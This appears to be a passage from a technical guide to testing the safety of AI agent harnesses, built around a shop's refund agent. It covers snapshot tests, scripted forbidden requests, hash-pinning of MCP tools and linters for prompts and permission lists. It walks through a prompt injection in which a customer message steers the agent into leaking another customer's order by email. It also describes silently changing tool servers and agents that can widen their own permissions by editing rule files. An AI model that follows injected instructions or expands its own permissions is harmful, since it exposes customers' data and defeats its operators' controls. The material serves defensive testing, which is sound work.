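| Cancels only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Requires the agent to read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Enforces the baggage rules | 42 | 2 |
| Forbids changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

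The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement, while the baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time. A deterministic check applies its rule the same way on every run, even if the developer encoded it incorrectly.

A correct gate prevents the forbidden change, but the agent can still fail the task. In one task, the gate repeatedly rejected GPT-4o-mini's attempts, and the model failed all five times. In another, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gate, but in at most one of 16 without it.

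Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well as the gates. They argue that it couldn't help with the lying customer, because the model's error there is about the facts, not the rule. For the other failures, the question is open. They also evaluated the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, and found no benefit in retail tasks whose tools already enforced the rules.

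A snapshot test of the airline's policy would have passed before each of these runs. For the shop, the closest equivalent to the cancellation gate is a check that adds up all refunds on an order and rejects any payment that takes the total above $200 without a recorded approval. That check would also stop the two $190 refunds.

### What a deleted sentence can do

The wording of a prompt can still affect how a model behaves. In one sentence of the prompt, Guo reminded the models that most submissions are not accepted and asked them not to inflate or deflate their scores. Removing that sentence raised the share of papers on the accept side by 8 to 21 percentage points in each of the four models tested. The length limit in Claude Code and the blocks that Mason removed also had measurable effects.

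Accidentally deleting a safety rule is therefore a hazard. If someone removes the $200 sentence while reorganising the prompt, the model has no other source for the limit. A snapshot test catches the deletion on its first run, with almost no effort, before any customer writes in. Behavioural evaluation could miss it. If the agent without the rule paid an unapproved refund in one test conversation out of ten, a set of 20 conversations would contain no such payment about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

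How much the wording matters depends on the model. When Guo replaced Claude Code's long system prompt with a single line, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted fell from 82% to 57%, while all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same. Across all the changes to the prompt and the surrounding software, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 points, while the gap between the older and newer versions was always at least 43 points.

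For that task, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt text that a snapshot test checks. Developers can catch some model changes by storing the model's identifier and reasoning effort in the same snapshot as the prompt. The test then fails when a colleague changes either of them, as Anthropic did on 4 March, and the team knows to rerun its evaluations. The test would still pass after a change on the provider's side, like the one in Sonnet 4.6. A team can notice that kind of change only by running the same evaluations on a schedule.

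## What do tests of tool lists and permission rules establish?

The harness applies the shop's tool list and permission list whatever the model requests, but it doesn't enforce the $200 rule in the prompt. The shop can test the lists by comparing the tools' names or their full definitions, or by making a forbidden request and checking that the harness blocks it.

### Comparing names

The simplest test checks the names of the tools the harness offers the model against a stated list. Pydantic's documentation for its agent framework, Pydantic AI, describes a stand-in model that records what the harness last sent it. The example test runs an agent that should have no tools and asserts that the recorded tool list is empty. The shop's test would assert that the list contains exactly look_up_order, issue_refund and send_email.

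Checking the tool list that reaches the model is better than checking the one in a configuration file, because code in between may add tools. Pydantic's stand-in model calls every tool by default, so the shop should replace the code behind issue_refund and send_email with harmless versions before running the test.

The test can require exactly these three tools or at most these three. "At most" is enough to limit what the agent can do, but a missing tool can also cause harm. Without look_up_order, the agent might issue refunds on the customer's word alone.

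### Comparing full definitions

A tool can become more powerful while its name stays the same. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real case from Desktop Commander, a tool server that lets agents run commands. In one release, its execute_command tool accepted a command and a time limit. In the next, it also accepted the name of the shell that should interpret the command, a change that a test of tool names would have missed. People who had written rules for one shell could no longer tell from those rules what might run.

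A snapshot test of the full definition would have failed. In pull request 18707 of Gemini CLI's GitHub repository, aishaneeshah added such snapshots for six tools, including the one that runs shell commands. Gemini CLI can describe the same tool differently to different models, so the test stores each definition for two models and makes 12 comparisons. It checks only those six tools, so it would still pass if somebody added a seventh, but a test of tool names would catch the addition.

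pkg.go.dev's *toolsnaps* (2025) documents a similar test package from GitHub's own tool server. On a build server, its test fails if the stored copy is missing, so nobody can get a changed definition through by deleting the old copy.

Both kinds of comparison establish the first of the four claims, that the list is as approved, but they don't show what the harness does when the model requests something that isn't on the list. Suppose the shop's agent once had a run_shell tool, and a developer stopped offering it to the model but left the code that runs it. Both comparisons would pass, but if the model requests run_shell anyway, perhaps because an old instruction file mentions it, the harness might run the command.

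### Making a forbidden request

A scripted model that makes a forbidden request every time can test whether the harness refuses it. Running the real model and waiting for such a request is a poor test, because the model may never make one and the harness's response would remain unknown.

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) use scripted models to test agents in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. In one test, a driver-support agent runs on prepared outputs until the driver asks for winter tyres. The real model then takes over, and the test checks the trace to see whether the agent booked the right appointment.

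To test a safety rule, the shop would script the forbidden request. Pydantic offers a stand-in model for this, whose outputs come from a function the developer writes. The shop could run this test in a disposable environment.

1. The scripted model requests run_shell with a harmless command that creates an empty file.
2. The harness handles the request with its real permission check and the shop's real permission list.
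3. The test asserts that the harness returned a refusal and that the file does not exist.
4. The scripted model requests look_up_order, and the test asserts that this call succeeds. Otherwise, a harness that refused everything would pass.
5. The test lifts the ban, repeats the shell request and asserts that the file now appears. This confirms that the test would have noticed a command that ran.

Kohl and colleagues warn that a test of how components work together reveals little if stand-ins replace all of them. A test of permission rules therefore has to run the real permission check.

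This test supports the second claim, that the harness enforces the rule. An ordinary permission check depends only on the request, so its result is the same whether the request came from a script, a confused model or a manipulated one. Ameur and colleagues give the same reason for using a scripted model. The argument fails if the harness uses another language model to approve requests, because that model's output can vary.

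A test that checks one refusal shows only that the harness refuses that request. For rules about whole tools, the shop can cover every tool by requesting each one the harness has code for, plus one with a made-up name, and asserting that the harness refuses all but the three permitted tools. Rules about arguments are harder to cover because an argument such as a shell command can take endlessly many forms. As Kohl and colleagues acknowledge, tests based on the structure of the code also can't detect a feature that nobody implemented. For example, the shop's harness has no limit on refunds, and no test of its existing rules will reveal that.

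The three tests catch different faults:

| Change to the shop's agent | Test of names | Snapshot of all definitions | Scripted shell request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness offers the model run_shell, but the permission list still forbids it | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| issue_refund accepts a new argument, the account to pay | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A code change skips the permission check | Passes | Passes | Fails |
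| The code behind look_up_order starts to alter orders | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### An upper bound on what the agent can do

If tests of the tool list and the permission rules all pass, together they can support an upper bound on what the agent can do directly. Let T be the set of permitted tools, and let X_t be the set of arguments the harness accepts for each tool t in T. Every action the agent takes is then a call t(x), with t in T and x in X_t, whatever the model outputs.

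The bound holds even if the model misunderstands the customer or follows an attacker's instructions. A behavioural evaluation can't support such a claim, because it covers only the outputs the model happened to produce. The bound applies only to direct actions, so an email from the agent might still persuade an employee to do something that none of the agent's tools can do.

The bound can also be very loose. If issue_refund accepts amounts up to $1,000 and the harness allows 50 calls per conversation, the agent could pay out $50,000. Capping each unapproved refund at $200 in the harness would reduce this to $10,000. A cap on the total would reduce it further, but enforcing it requires keeping track of earlier calls.

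The bound rests on four assumptions:

- Every action passes through the permission check (complete mediation).
- Each tool does only what its name suggests.
- The tool list stays the same while the agent runs.
- The agent cannot edit the rules.

### Actions that bypass the check

A correct rule is not enough if the software does not apply it to every action. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, Claude Code did not always enforce a correctly configured deny rule, and version 2.1.7 fixed this.

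A scripted request tests only the route it takes through the harness. To look for other routes, the shop can run all its scripted conversations with an empty permission list and record every payment, email and file change that the agent's tools attempt. If an empty list permits nothing, the record should be empty, and any entry is an action that bypassed the check.

The tests would miss any route that none of the scripted conversations use. The shop can close many of these routes by giving the passwords for the payment and email services only to the process that contains the permission check. Other code then cannot use those services, even if somebody writes it to skip the check.

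The shop's permission check also can't block a web search that the model provider runs on its own servers. The shop can prevent these searches only by leaving the search tool out of its requests to the provider. A test of names can confirm that the tool is absent if it also covers the tools that the provider runs.

### Tools that do more than their names suggest

A short tool list can still permit almost anything. An agent whose only tool runs unrestricted shell commands can read, change and delete files and send them elsewhere. Forbidding a separate write_file tool achieves little, because a shell command can write the same file. Forbidding particular commands helps only if no other command can do the same job.

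Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, also warns in a blog post on tool annotations that a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestrained shell access leak data.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can mark a tool as read-only, but the mark is only a hint. According to the post, an untrusted server could mark a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. A test that every tool carries the mark therefore doesn't show what the tools do. For firm guarantees, the MCP project recommends network controls or sandboxing.

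The shop can examine its own tools more directly by running look_up_order against a copy of the order database and comparing the data before and after, although this covers only the orders it tries. It could also give the tool a database account that can read orders but not change them. The database would then stop the tool from changing any order, even if the tool's code were wrong.

### Tools that change after approval

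The shop controls the code of its own tools, but many agents use tools that somebody else runs. Suppose the shop gets send_email from an outside MCP server. The server publishes the tool's definition, and the harness passes it to the model. The server can add tools or change definitions later, even in the middle of a conversation. A test that ran during the shop's last build can't detect those changes.

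Some programs accept such changes automatically. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification* (Sørnes and Zubiaga) makes the Zed code editor reload its tools whenever a server announces a new list, so users don't have to restart the server. In the July 2026 version of MCP, programs receive these announcements only if they opt in (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool lists also carry caching hints, so an agent may keep using an old list for a while. A harness that checks for changes has to do so whenever it fetches the list, whether or not the server has announced anything.

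Changes to servers are common. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses, and 4.2% had moved a network address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not store tool definitions, so the study could not count changes to them.

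#### Pinning by hash

The usual defence is to pin each tool to the definition that somebody approved.

1. When the shop approves a tool, the harness computes a hash of its full definition and stores it.
2. Whenever the harness receives a tool list, it computes the hashes again.
3. If a hash differs or a tool is new, the harness hides that tool from the model and refuses calls to it until a person approves the new definition.

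For example, the shop might have a rule that the "to" address of an email must belong to the customer. If the email provider adds a "bcc" argument, the agent can send copies to anybody without breaking the rule. The tool's name stays the same and all old calls still work, but the hash changes, so the harness withholds the tool.

The hash has to cover the whole tool definition. A security scanner called mcp-scan used to hash only the description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's argument format. They examined eight products that use or inspect MCP tools and could determine how six responded when the format was changed to accept more than before. None of the six asked the user to approve the tool again. According to its documentation, Claude Code matches permission rules to tool names, so a rule that allows a tool would still allow it after such a change.

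Pinning can generate many approval requests. Ameur and colleagues applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, published over 21 months. Many updates were compatible, meaning every old call remained valid, but 412 compatible changes also let the agent supply input the old format did not accept. At least 76 of those affected what the tool acted on, where data went or how an action ran.

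| When the harness asks for approval again | Requests for approval | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to the argument format | 1,197 | 0 |
| When the new format may accept more than the old one | 645 | 0 |
| When some old calls may no longer work | 617 | 412 |

Ameur and colleagues' own rule produced 645 requests, about a third as many as full pinning, and still caught every widening in the sample. But it ignores changes to descriptions, which the model reads and which can contain instructions. The numbers come from a small set of popular packages, a few of which caused most of the serious changes. Even 645 requests are enough to encourage the habitual approval that critics of snapshot tests describe.

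#### The same definition with different behaviour

A hash of the definition does not cover the code behind the tool. If the email provider starts keeping a copy of every message for itself, the definition and its hash stay the same. In Ameur and colleagues' staged attacks, a change of this kind got past every rule they tried, including pinning.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, with the version numbers fixed. Seven tools (12%) began to respond differently. The changes may have been harmless, but a hash of the tool definitions would not have revealed them.

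Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved, then later repeating a random selection of those inputs and checking the responses. In an experiment where tools kept their descriptions but changed their behaviour, the agent received corrupted data in 15 of 16 tasks without this check and in 9 with it.

The method misses changes that the test inputs don't trigger. It would also miss the provider's secret copies, because the agent receives the same response as before. Since every check calls the tool, the shop could use the method on issue_refund only if the payment service had a test mode.

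### Rules that the agent can edit

The shop's agent can't edit a file of permission rules because its tool list has no tool that writes files. Coding agents, however, often have to write files in the project that contains their rules. If the harness rereads those rules before each call or at the start of each session, an agent could add a permission with an ordinary edit. The permission check would then correctly apply the edited rules and allow a call that the original rules did not.

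A test with a scripted model can check whether an agent can expand its own permissions by editing the permission list. The model tries to use each file-writing tool to add run_shell to the list, then requests run_shell. The test asserts that the harness refuses both the edit and the command. It then starts a new session and requests the command again, because a harness may load its rules only once per session, so an edit would not take effect until the next one.

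If the agent has a shell, the test can't try every command that might change the rules file. It is safer to store the rules under an account whose files the agent's processes can't modify. Stored hashes and records of past approvals need the same protection, because an agent that can replace a hash can approve a tool.

### Permitted tools that combine badly

Even if all four assumptions hold, permitted calls can cause harm when combined. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in a message, web page or file as an instruction. The shop's agent is vulnerable to an injection that uses only approved tools.

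1. A customer complains about a broken coffee machine. The message also contains a sentence, written to look like a note from the shop, that tells the agent to email the details of somebody else's order to an outside address.
2. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and requests look_up_order with the other customer's order number. The permission list allows the tool, so the harness runs it.
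3. The order record, with a name and home address, enters the prompt.
4. The model requests send_email with those details. The permission list allows this tool too, and the email goes out.

All three kinds of test pass before and after the leak, because the tool names and definitions are exactly as approved and the harness would still have refused a shell command. The upper bound on the agent's actions is also correct, since it always included reading any order and emailing anyone.

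A Model Context Protocol post calls this problem the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The post mentions a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. It argues that the risk depends on the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers. Whether a tool that searches emails is safe depends on what else the agent can do.

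A test can check for such combinations if somebody labels the tools. Willison (2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, meaning one that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The test fails if an agent has tools of both colours. Labels also keep the work manageable, because thirty tools form 4,060 groups of three but need only thirty labels.

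The shop's approved list would fail this test. Customers' messages are red, as is look_up_order if order records contain text that customers typed, and issue_refund and send_email are blue. The shop can't simply separate the colours, because a support agent that never reads customers' messages would be useless.

Removing send_email would not solve the problem either. The attacker is a customer who reads the agent's replies, so the model could put the stolen address in a reply. A test of the tool list doesn't cover replies, because they aren't tool calls.

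Narrowing the tools works better. The harness can take the customer's identity from the login, where the model can't change it, and let look_up_order return only that customer's orders. A test can have a scripted model request another customer's order and assert that the harness refuses. This restriction means an instruction injected in a customer's message can expose only that customer's data. Text from other people, such as a seller's note in the order record, could still contain an instruction to send the customer's data elsewhere. The shop can prevent that by having the harness fill in the recipient's address from the customer's account.

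Labels depend on judgement, and names are a poor guide to them. Two *SchemaCaps* researchers separately judged whether 176 tool arguments gave an agent real power, such as choosing where data goes, and agreed on 84%. A program that guessed from the arguments' names was wrong on a quarter of those it flagged and missed at least 40% of those it should have flagged. A person should therefore assign the labels and review them when a definition changes. The test should also run on the full tool list after all servers have connected, because one server's tools may be harmless until a user adds another server.

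## What can linters find in prompts, tool descriptions and policies?

A linter checks files for known faults without comparing them to an approved copy. A test that fails when an agent has both red and blue tools is a simple linter. Programmers have long used linters on ordinary code, and some now run them on prompts, tool definitions and permission lists. A linter can find faults that have been there since the first version, which a snapshot test would have stored as correct.

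### How a linter works

A linter never runs the agent. It works in three steps:

1. **Parse.** It splits each file into parts. A permission list becomes separate entries, a tool definition becomes a name, a description and arguments, and a prompt becomes headings and sentences.
2. **Match.** It compares the parts with its rules. Each rule describes one fault, often as a text pattern or a few lines of code.
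3. **Report.** It lists every match with its file, line and severity. On a build server, the result can also block the change.

*PermitLint*, a linter for the permission settings of Claude Code and Codex, returns exit code 2 if it finds a serious problem and exit code 1 if the scan fails or finds no policy files. Without exit code 1, a misspelt folder name could look like a clean result.

Most rules for agents concern format, known hazards or meaning. Suppose the shop's prompt has grown over a year of edits by several people. A linter might then report one finding of each kind:

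| Kind of rule | Finding in the shop's files | How the linter detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The prompt tells the model to call get_order, but the tool is now named look_up_order | It compares tool names in the prompt with the tool list |
| Known hazard | The prompt contains the payment service's secret key | It searches for text in the format of a key |
| Meaning | One sentence requires a manager's approval above $200, and another says to settle every complaint in one reply without involving colleagues | It asks a language model whether any instructions conflict |

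The first two checks give the same result every time. The third depends on a model's judgement, which can vary.

### Missing fields and dead references

Format rules check whether files are complete and consistent with each other. The PyPI page for *agnix*, one such linter, advertises 454 rules for instruction files, skills, tool servers and other configuration. The linter can also repair some faults automatically, but repairs can change text that the model reads, so the shop should run its snapshot tests afterwards.

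A missing field can affect safety. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) ran a linter on 3,171 public repositories, 2,660 of which contained an assembled agent setup. In 22 setups, a subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates work) had no description. Claude Code skips such subagents, according to its documentation. If the shop had a subagent that reviewed refunds, leaving out its description could stop the reviews.

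Dead references are hard to detect. A rule for finding references to missing files flagged 33.1% of the setups. Kapner and colleagues had a program classify 112 of these alerts, and it classified 49 as dead references, 21 as wrong paths to real files, and 42 as references to files that the agent was supposed to create.

Tool descriptions have similar faults. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and counted 7,894 repeated tool names, 3,449 wrong explanations of parameters and 3,093 missing descriptions of return values. Repeated names cause trouble when an agent connects to two servers that both offer a tool called read_file. A linter can find repeated names by comparing them, but it has to interpret the text to find a wrong explanation.

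Linter rules about writing style tend to match almost every prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) ran a linter called PromptLint on 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, so their accuracy is uncertain. The rule against long sentences matched 386 prompts (95%), and the rule against vague quantities matched 87%.

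The number of long-sentence warnings correlated at 0.99 with prompt length, so the rule measured little besides length. Its results also agreed only weakly with those of a standard readability program, because the two split lists and code into sentences differently. A warning that appears on nearly every prompt can't help a developer decide which prompts to fix, and it may make a more serious warning easier to miss.

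### Secrets and over-broad permissions

Rules for known hazards look for settings and text that are risky in most agents. In the repositories that Kapner and colleagues scanned, 409 of the 2,660 setups (15.4%) had at least one of three hazards:

- **Unpinned tool servers (260 setups).** The configuration starts a server from a software package without naming the version, so a later start may run different code. This affected 24.5% of the setups that configured any MCP server.
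- **Broad permission to run commands (67 setups).** For example, some settings allowed any Python program.
- **Skills that approve broad sets of tools in advance (101 setups).** While such a skill is active, the agent can use these tools without asking.

A broad permission increases what the agent can do, whether or not the model ever uses it. A linter warning about such a permission is therefore useful even without evidence about the model's behaviour.

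The linter still has to interpret the permission as the harness does. Kapner and colleagues' linter originally treated permission to run any find command as permission to run any program, because find can search for files and then run another program on each. But according to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule does not automatically approve the forms of find that run programs or delete files. A second program the team wrote to check the linter's results made the same mistake. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

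What a setting does can also change between versions. Kapner and colleagues note that a project's own setting for bypassing permission checks stopped taking effect in Claude Code 2.1.257. A linter that ignores the version will be wrong about that setting in either the versions before the change or those after it.

Searching for secrets produces false alarms too. PromptLint's rule for secrets matched four of the 407 prompts, but none contained a real credential. The four prompts contained instructions about access tokens and environment variables, which a simple text pattern can't distinguish from real secrets.

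Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, report much better results for a linter with 57 rules. It reads an agent's Python code, credentials and tool-server settings. The team tested it on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, which gives two standard measures:

- **Recall**, the share of real faults found, was 40/42, or 95.24%.
- **Precision**, the share of findings that were real faults, was 40/46, or 86.96%.

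Semgrep, a widely used general-purpose code scanner, found only 10 of the 42, partly because it had no rules for tool-server settings. All six of Agent Audit's false alarms came from rules for those settings. The team that wrote Agent Audit also assembled the samples, so the linter's recall on other people's agents is probably lower.

Combinations of hazards are harder to detect. Kapner and colleagues tried a rule that looked for connections between a component that reads credentials and one that uses the network. It flagged six repositories, but none had the suspected leak. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it, and the sixth was counting tokens of text.

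### Contradictory instructions

The shop's two sentences about refunds and quick replies share almost no words, so a text pattern wouldn't match them. Patsakis and colleagues searched for pairs of opposing phrases and found that 286 of the 407 prompts asked for both brevity and thoroughness. As they point out, this does not prove a contradiction, because a prompt may ask for short chat messages but thorough reports.

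Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, used a more careful method on the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code:

1. Mason labelled each of the prompt's 56 blocks with its topic and whether it required, forbade, advised or informed.
2. Five rules defined what to look for, such as one block requiring what another forbids.
3. Applying every rule to every pairing of blocks would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks. Keeping only pairs with related topics and suitable labels left 100 to 200.
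4. Ordinary code checked for simple faults such as copied text, and a language model judged the rest.

The analysis identified 21 patterns of interference: four direct contradictions, 13 overlaps, two unclear priorities and two hidden dependencies. All four contradictions concerned a to-do list tool. A general section required the model to always use it, while the instructions for committing code and opening pull requests prohibited it. Many readers would treat the narrower instructions as exceptions, and a model might too.

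Mason estimates that a program could find 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model. The program would need the blocks to be correctly labelled first, a step Mason did by hand. The 21 patterns were both the result and the reference for checking it, so the method's precision and recall are unknown.

Mason also asked language models to read the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and note anything interesting, which produced another 152 findings for $0.27. One was that Gemini CLI's prompt required an explanation before every tool call but also called for fewer than three lines of output. According to an October 2026 correction, nobody recorded whether each of the 152 findings was right.

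For the precision of a model as judge, there is better evidence from dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*. They collected 100 instruction files for coding agents from popular open-source projects and looked for six "smells", or signs of likely trouble. At least one appeared in 91 files. Two smells needed only counting: 42 files had 200 lines or more, and 24 had never changed since their creation. A small Gemini model judged the other four, and one of the researchers reviewed every case it flagged:

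| Smell | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that other tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Includes specialised instructions that belong in a skill | 35 | 29 |
| Refers to a document without saying what it is for | 16 | 14 |
| Contains conflicting instructions | 28 | 16 |

Precision was lowest for conflicting instructions, at 57%. In one confirmed case, the instructions gave the agent two different folders for new components. The review covered only what the model had flagged, so the number of conflicts it missed is unknown.

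Research on other documents suggests that a model could miss many conflicts. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a search for conflicts in police policies. Its retrieval step found the matching passage for 57.1% of the known conflicts, and its judge recognised 73.1% of conflicts when given both passages. The estimated recall is therefore about 42% (0.571 × 0.731). This estimate is based on few conflicts, and a system prompt doesn't need the retrieval step because it is short enough to give to a model whole.

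False alarms are also common when models look for contradictions in privacy policies. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best combination of model and prompt reached only 26.3% precision on this task. The shop can use a model to suggest conflicts, but a person should review them before they block a change. If permission rules are written as logical conditions, a solver can find contradictions exactly.

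### Faults that depend on what the developer intended

Some faults are hard for any linter to find because nothing in the file shows that they are faults. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, though it examined harness code rather than prompts. The code was from OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

The researchers collected 446 publicly reported vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, each with the code as it was before the repair. They wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, based on the 229 reports from before April 2026. They then tested the rules once on the 217 later reports:

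| Scanner | Recall with general rules | Recall with agent-specific rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Recall on the later reports was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so the rules were not merely fitted to the earlier cases. But the study counted a vulnerability as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the repair changed, even for an unrelated reason, so the true recall may be lower.

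Results varied greatly with the kind of fault. Both scanners found 13 of 15 faults involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An agent may be allowed to write only in one folder, but a link in that folder can lead outside it. The faulty code tends to open a path without first checking where it leads, and a rule can search for that pattern.

A linter can detect an incomplete deny list only if somebody has specified what the list should contain. Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent whose deny list blocks one program for sending files over the internet but omits another. The list is well formed and the code that applies it is correct, so there is no faulty pattern to match. Even with the added rules, Semgrep found six of the 16 faults of this kind and CodeQL found eight.

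Access rights raise the same problem. Suppose look_up_order returns any order whose number the model supplies. That code may be correct in an agent for warehouse staff, but in the shop's customer support agent it exposes other people's addresses. A linter can't distinguish the two cases using only the code, because they differ in who is supposed to see the orders.

If a project has a standard function for checking access, however, a rule can look for code that doesn't call it. This probably explains why CodeQL found about 80% of the authorisation bypasses, while Semgrep, which examines only the immediately surrounding code, found 58%.

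High recall came with many false alarms. On the full OpenClaw code in June 2026, each scanner with the added rules produced more than 3,000 findings. Zhang, Li and colleagues reviewed 50 findings and judged six to be real matches (12% precision), all produced by narrow rules.

Developers can make more faults detectable by writing down what they intend. Barke and Murali propose three checks that a program could make before a refund agent runs:

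- **Valid arguments.** The refund must be more than zero and no more than the order's total.
- **Known sources.** The order number must come from the customer or an earlier tool call, so that the model can't invent one.
- **Correct order of steps.** The agent must not be able to reach issue_refund before it has confirmed that the item came back.

The third check would catch a workflow in which every tool call is valid but the refund comes too early. Their essay is a research proposal and does not measure how well such checks work. The checks also depend on a complete list of conditions. If nobody writes a condition that adds together refunds on the same order, the two $190 refunds would still pass.

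### What a clean report means

A clean report means that the linter found none of its listed patterns in the files it read. This assumes that it parsed the files correctly and that its rules match the version of the harness in use. The report doesn't cover faults outside the list. For example, the linter would miss a refund limit mistyped as $2,000, because the sentence is complete, contains no secret and contradicts nothing.

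Even for a listed fault, a clean report is only evidence. Suppose 20% of agents like the shop's have a certain fault, and a linter detects it 75% of the time. If false alarms are equally likely with or without the fault, the probability that an agent with a clean report has it is:

0.20 × 0.25 / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

The report has reduced the risk from 20% to about 6%. If recall were 50%, as for CodeQL and incomplete deny lists, the risk would fall only to 11%.

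A warning is not proof either. *PermitLint*'s instructions describe its findings as "static heuristics, not proof that a runtime is exploitable", and add that the findings don't prove the harness obeyed the file. Barke and Murali take a warning to mean that the configuration permits a bad run, whether or not one has happened. That is often reason enough to fix the configuration, since removing an unnecessary permission has little downside.

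### Do lint results predict what the agent does?

Few studies compare scores for an agent's files with the agent's behaviour, and those that do look at task performance rather than safety. Patsakis and colleagues do not determine whether differences between prompts change what deployed agents do, and *Arbiter* examined only text.

Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA linted skills and tested them on live agents in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*. They scored 145 skills with about 50 format and style rules, and 94.5% passed. A language model that judged the same documents passed 86.2%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, so at least one of them is not a close guide to how well a skill works.

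The team also ran agents on the same tasks with and without a skill. Across 947 comparisons covering 58 skills, the skill raised the agent's combined score 72.8% of the time. Some of the largest gains were in finding the right skill and following its steps. A linter can't measure either one because it doesn't run the agent.

Kevin and colleagues list several ways a well-written skill can fail. The agent may never load it, may run the wrong script, or may handle its instructions differently after a model update. *SkillCT* (2026), which assessed 4,098 public skills, also suggests that similar descriptions and structures don't always lead to equally stable behaviour.

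In *SkillEval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of document score did track agents' results. They recorded a language model's internal activity as it read strong and weak versions of skill documents, then scored other documents by how closely they resembled the strong ones. The scores covered qualities such as concrete detail and guidance on handling failures. Each quality's score correlated at 0.78 to 0.79 with how much a skill improved an agent's success rate.

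This does not show that lint scores would do as well. Han and colleagues measured the documents' content and excluded their one format rule from the comparison. Their sample also included examples chosen for their weaknesses, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. Clear, specific instructions may well help an agent even if filling in every required field does not.

Tool descriptions can change a model's behaviour too. In controlled tests, *From Docs to Descriptions* found that better descriptions made models choose a tool up to 260% more often. A good description could help the shop's agent find the right tool, but it could also help an attacker get a malicious tool chosen.

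The effect of contradictions depends on how the model resolves them. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested this with three families of open models. Increasing the sets of conflicting instructions from one to three, among eight instructions, did not clearly change the models' choices. In one example, five sources each named a different tool for the same job. The model pointed out the conflict and then followed the user's request over the operator's policy. That would be bad for the shop in a conflict about refunds, because the user is the person asking for the money.

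None of these studies tested whether agents with fewer lint warnings break fewer safety rules. The shop could measure the effect of its own contradiction by running the same customer conversations many times, with and without the sentence about settling complaints in one reply, and counting the unapproved refunds in each case.

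## How much of an agent do developers' own tests cover?

The shop could write every check described so far, but many developers of real agents have not written them all. Open-source projects publish their tests, so researchers can examine which parts of their agents the developers test and how many faults the tests catch.

### Where developers put their tests

Hasan and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2025 and selected 39 frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications that use them. The frameworks had 15,964 tests and the applications had 110,891. The researchers read a random sample of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests and noted which part of the agent each one tested.

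They sorted the parts into 13 categories, with names mostly from older research on systems of several agents. Three of them show the pattern:

| Category | What it includes | Share of framework tests | Share of application tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource artifacts | Tools, parsers, databases | 30% | 39% |
| Plan body | The language model | 5% | 5% |
| Trigger | Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

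According to the paper's abstract, tools and workflows take over 70% of testing effort. In the detailed results, however, they make up 65% of framework tests and 75.6% of application tests only when combined with two other categories. One covers outputs and logs, and the other covers limits on an agent, such as guardrails, access control and timeouts. A test of permission rules would probably fall into the limits category.

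It makes sense to concentrate on ordinary code, whose tests can support firm guarantees. The 1% for prompts is more worrying, though it doesn't prove neglect, since one snapshot test can cover a whole prompt. But excluding the ten applications with the most tests, the average is about 78 tests per application, and 1% of that is less than one test. Snapshot tests of any kind made up 5.3% of framework tests and 0.5% of application tests.

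These figures are rough. One per cent of either sample is about four tests, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.7%. The ten largest applications contain about 70% of all application tests and a similar share of the sample, so the results mostly describe those ten. The study covers only Python projects as they were in mid-2025, so it leaves out Gemini CLI, which is written in another language and has snapshot tests of its prompts.

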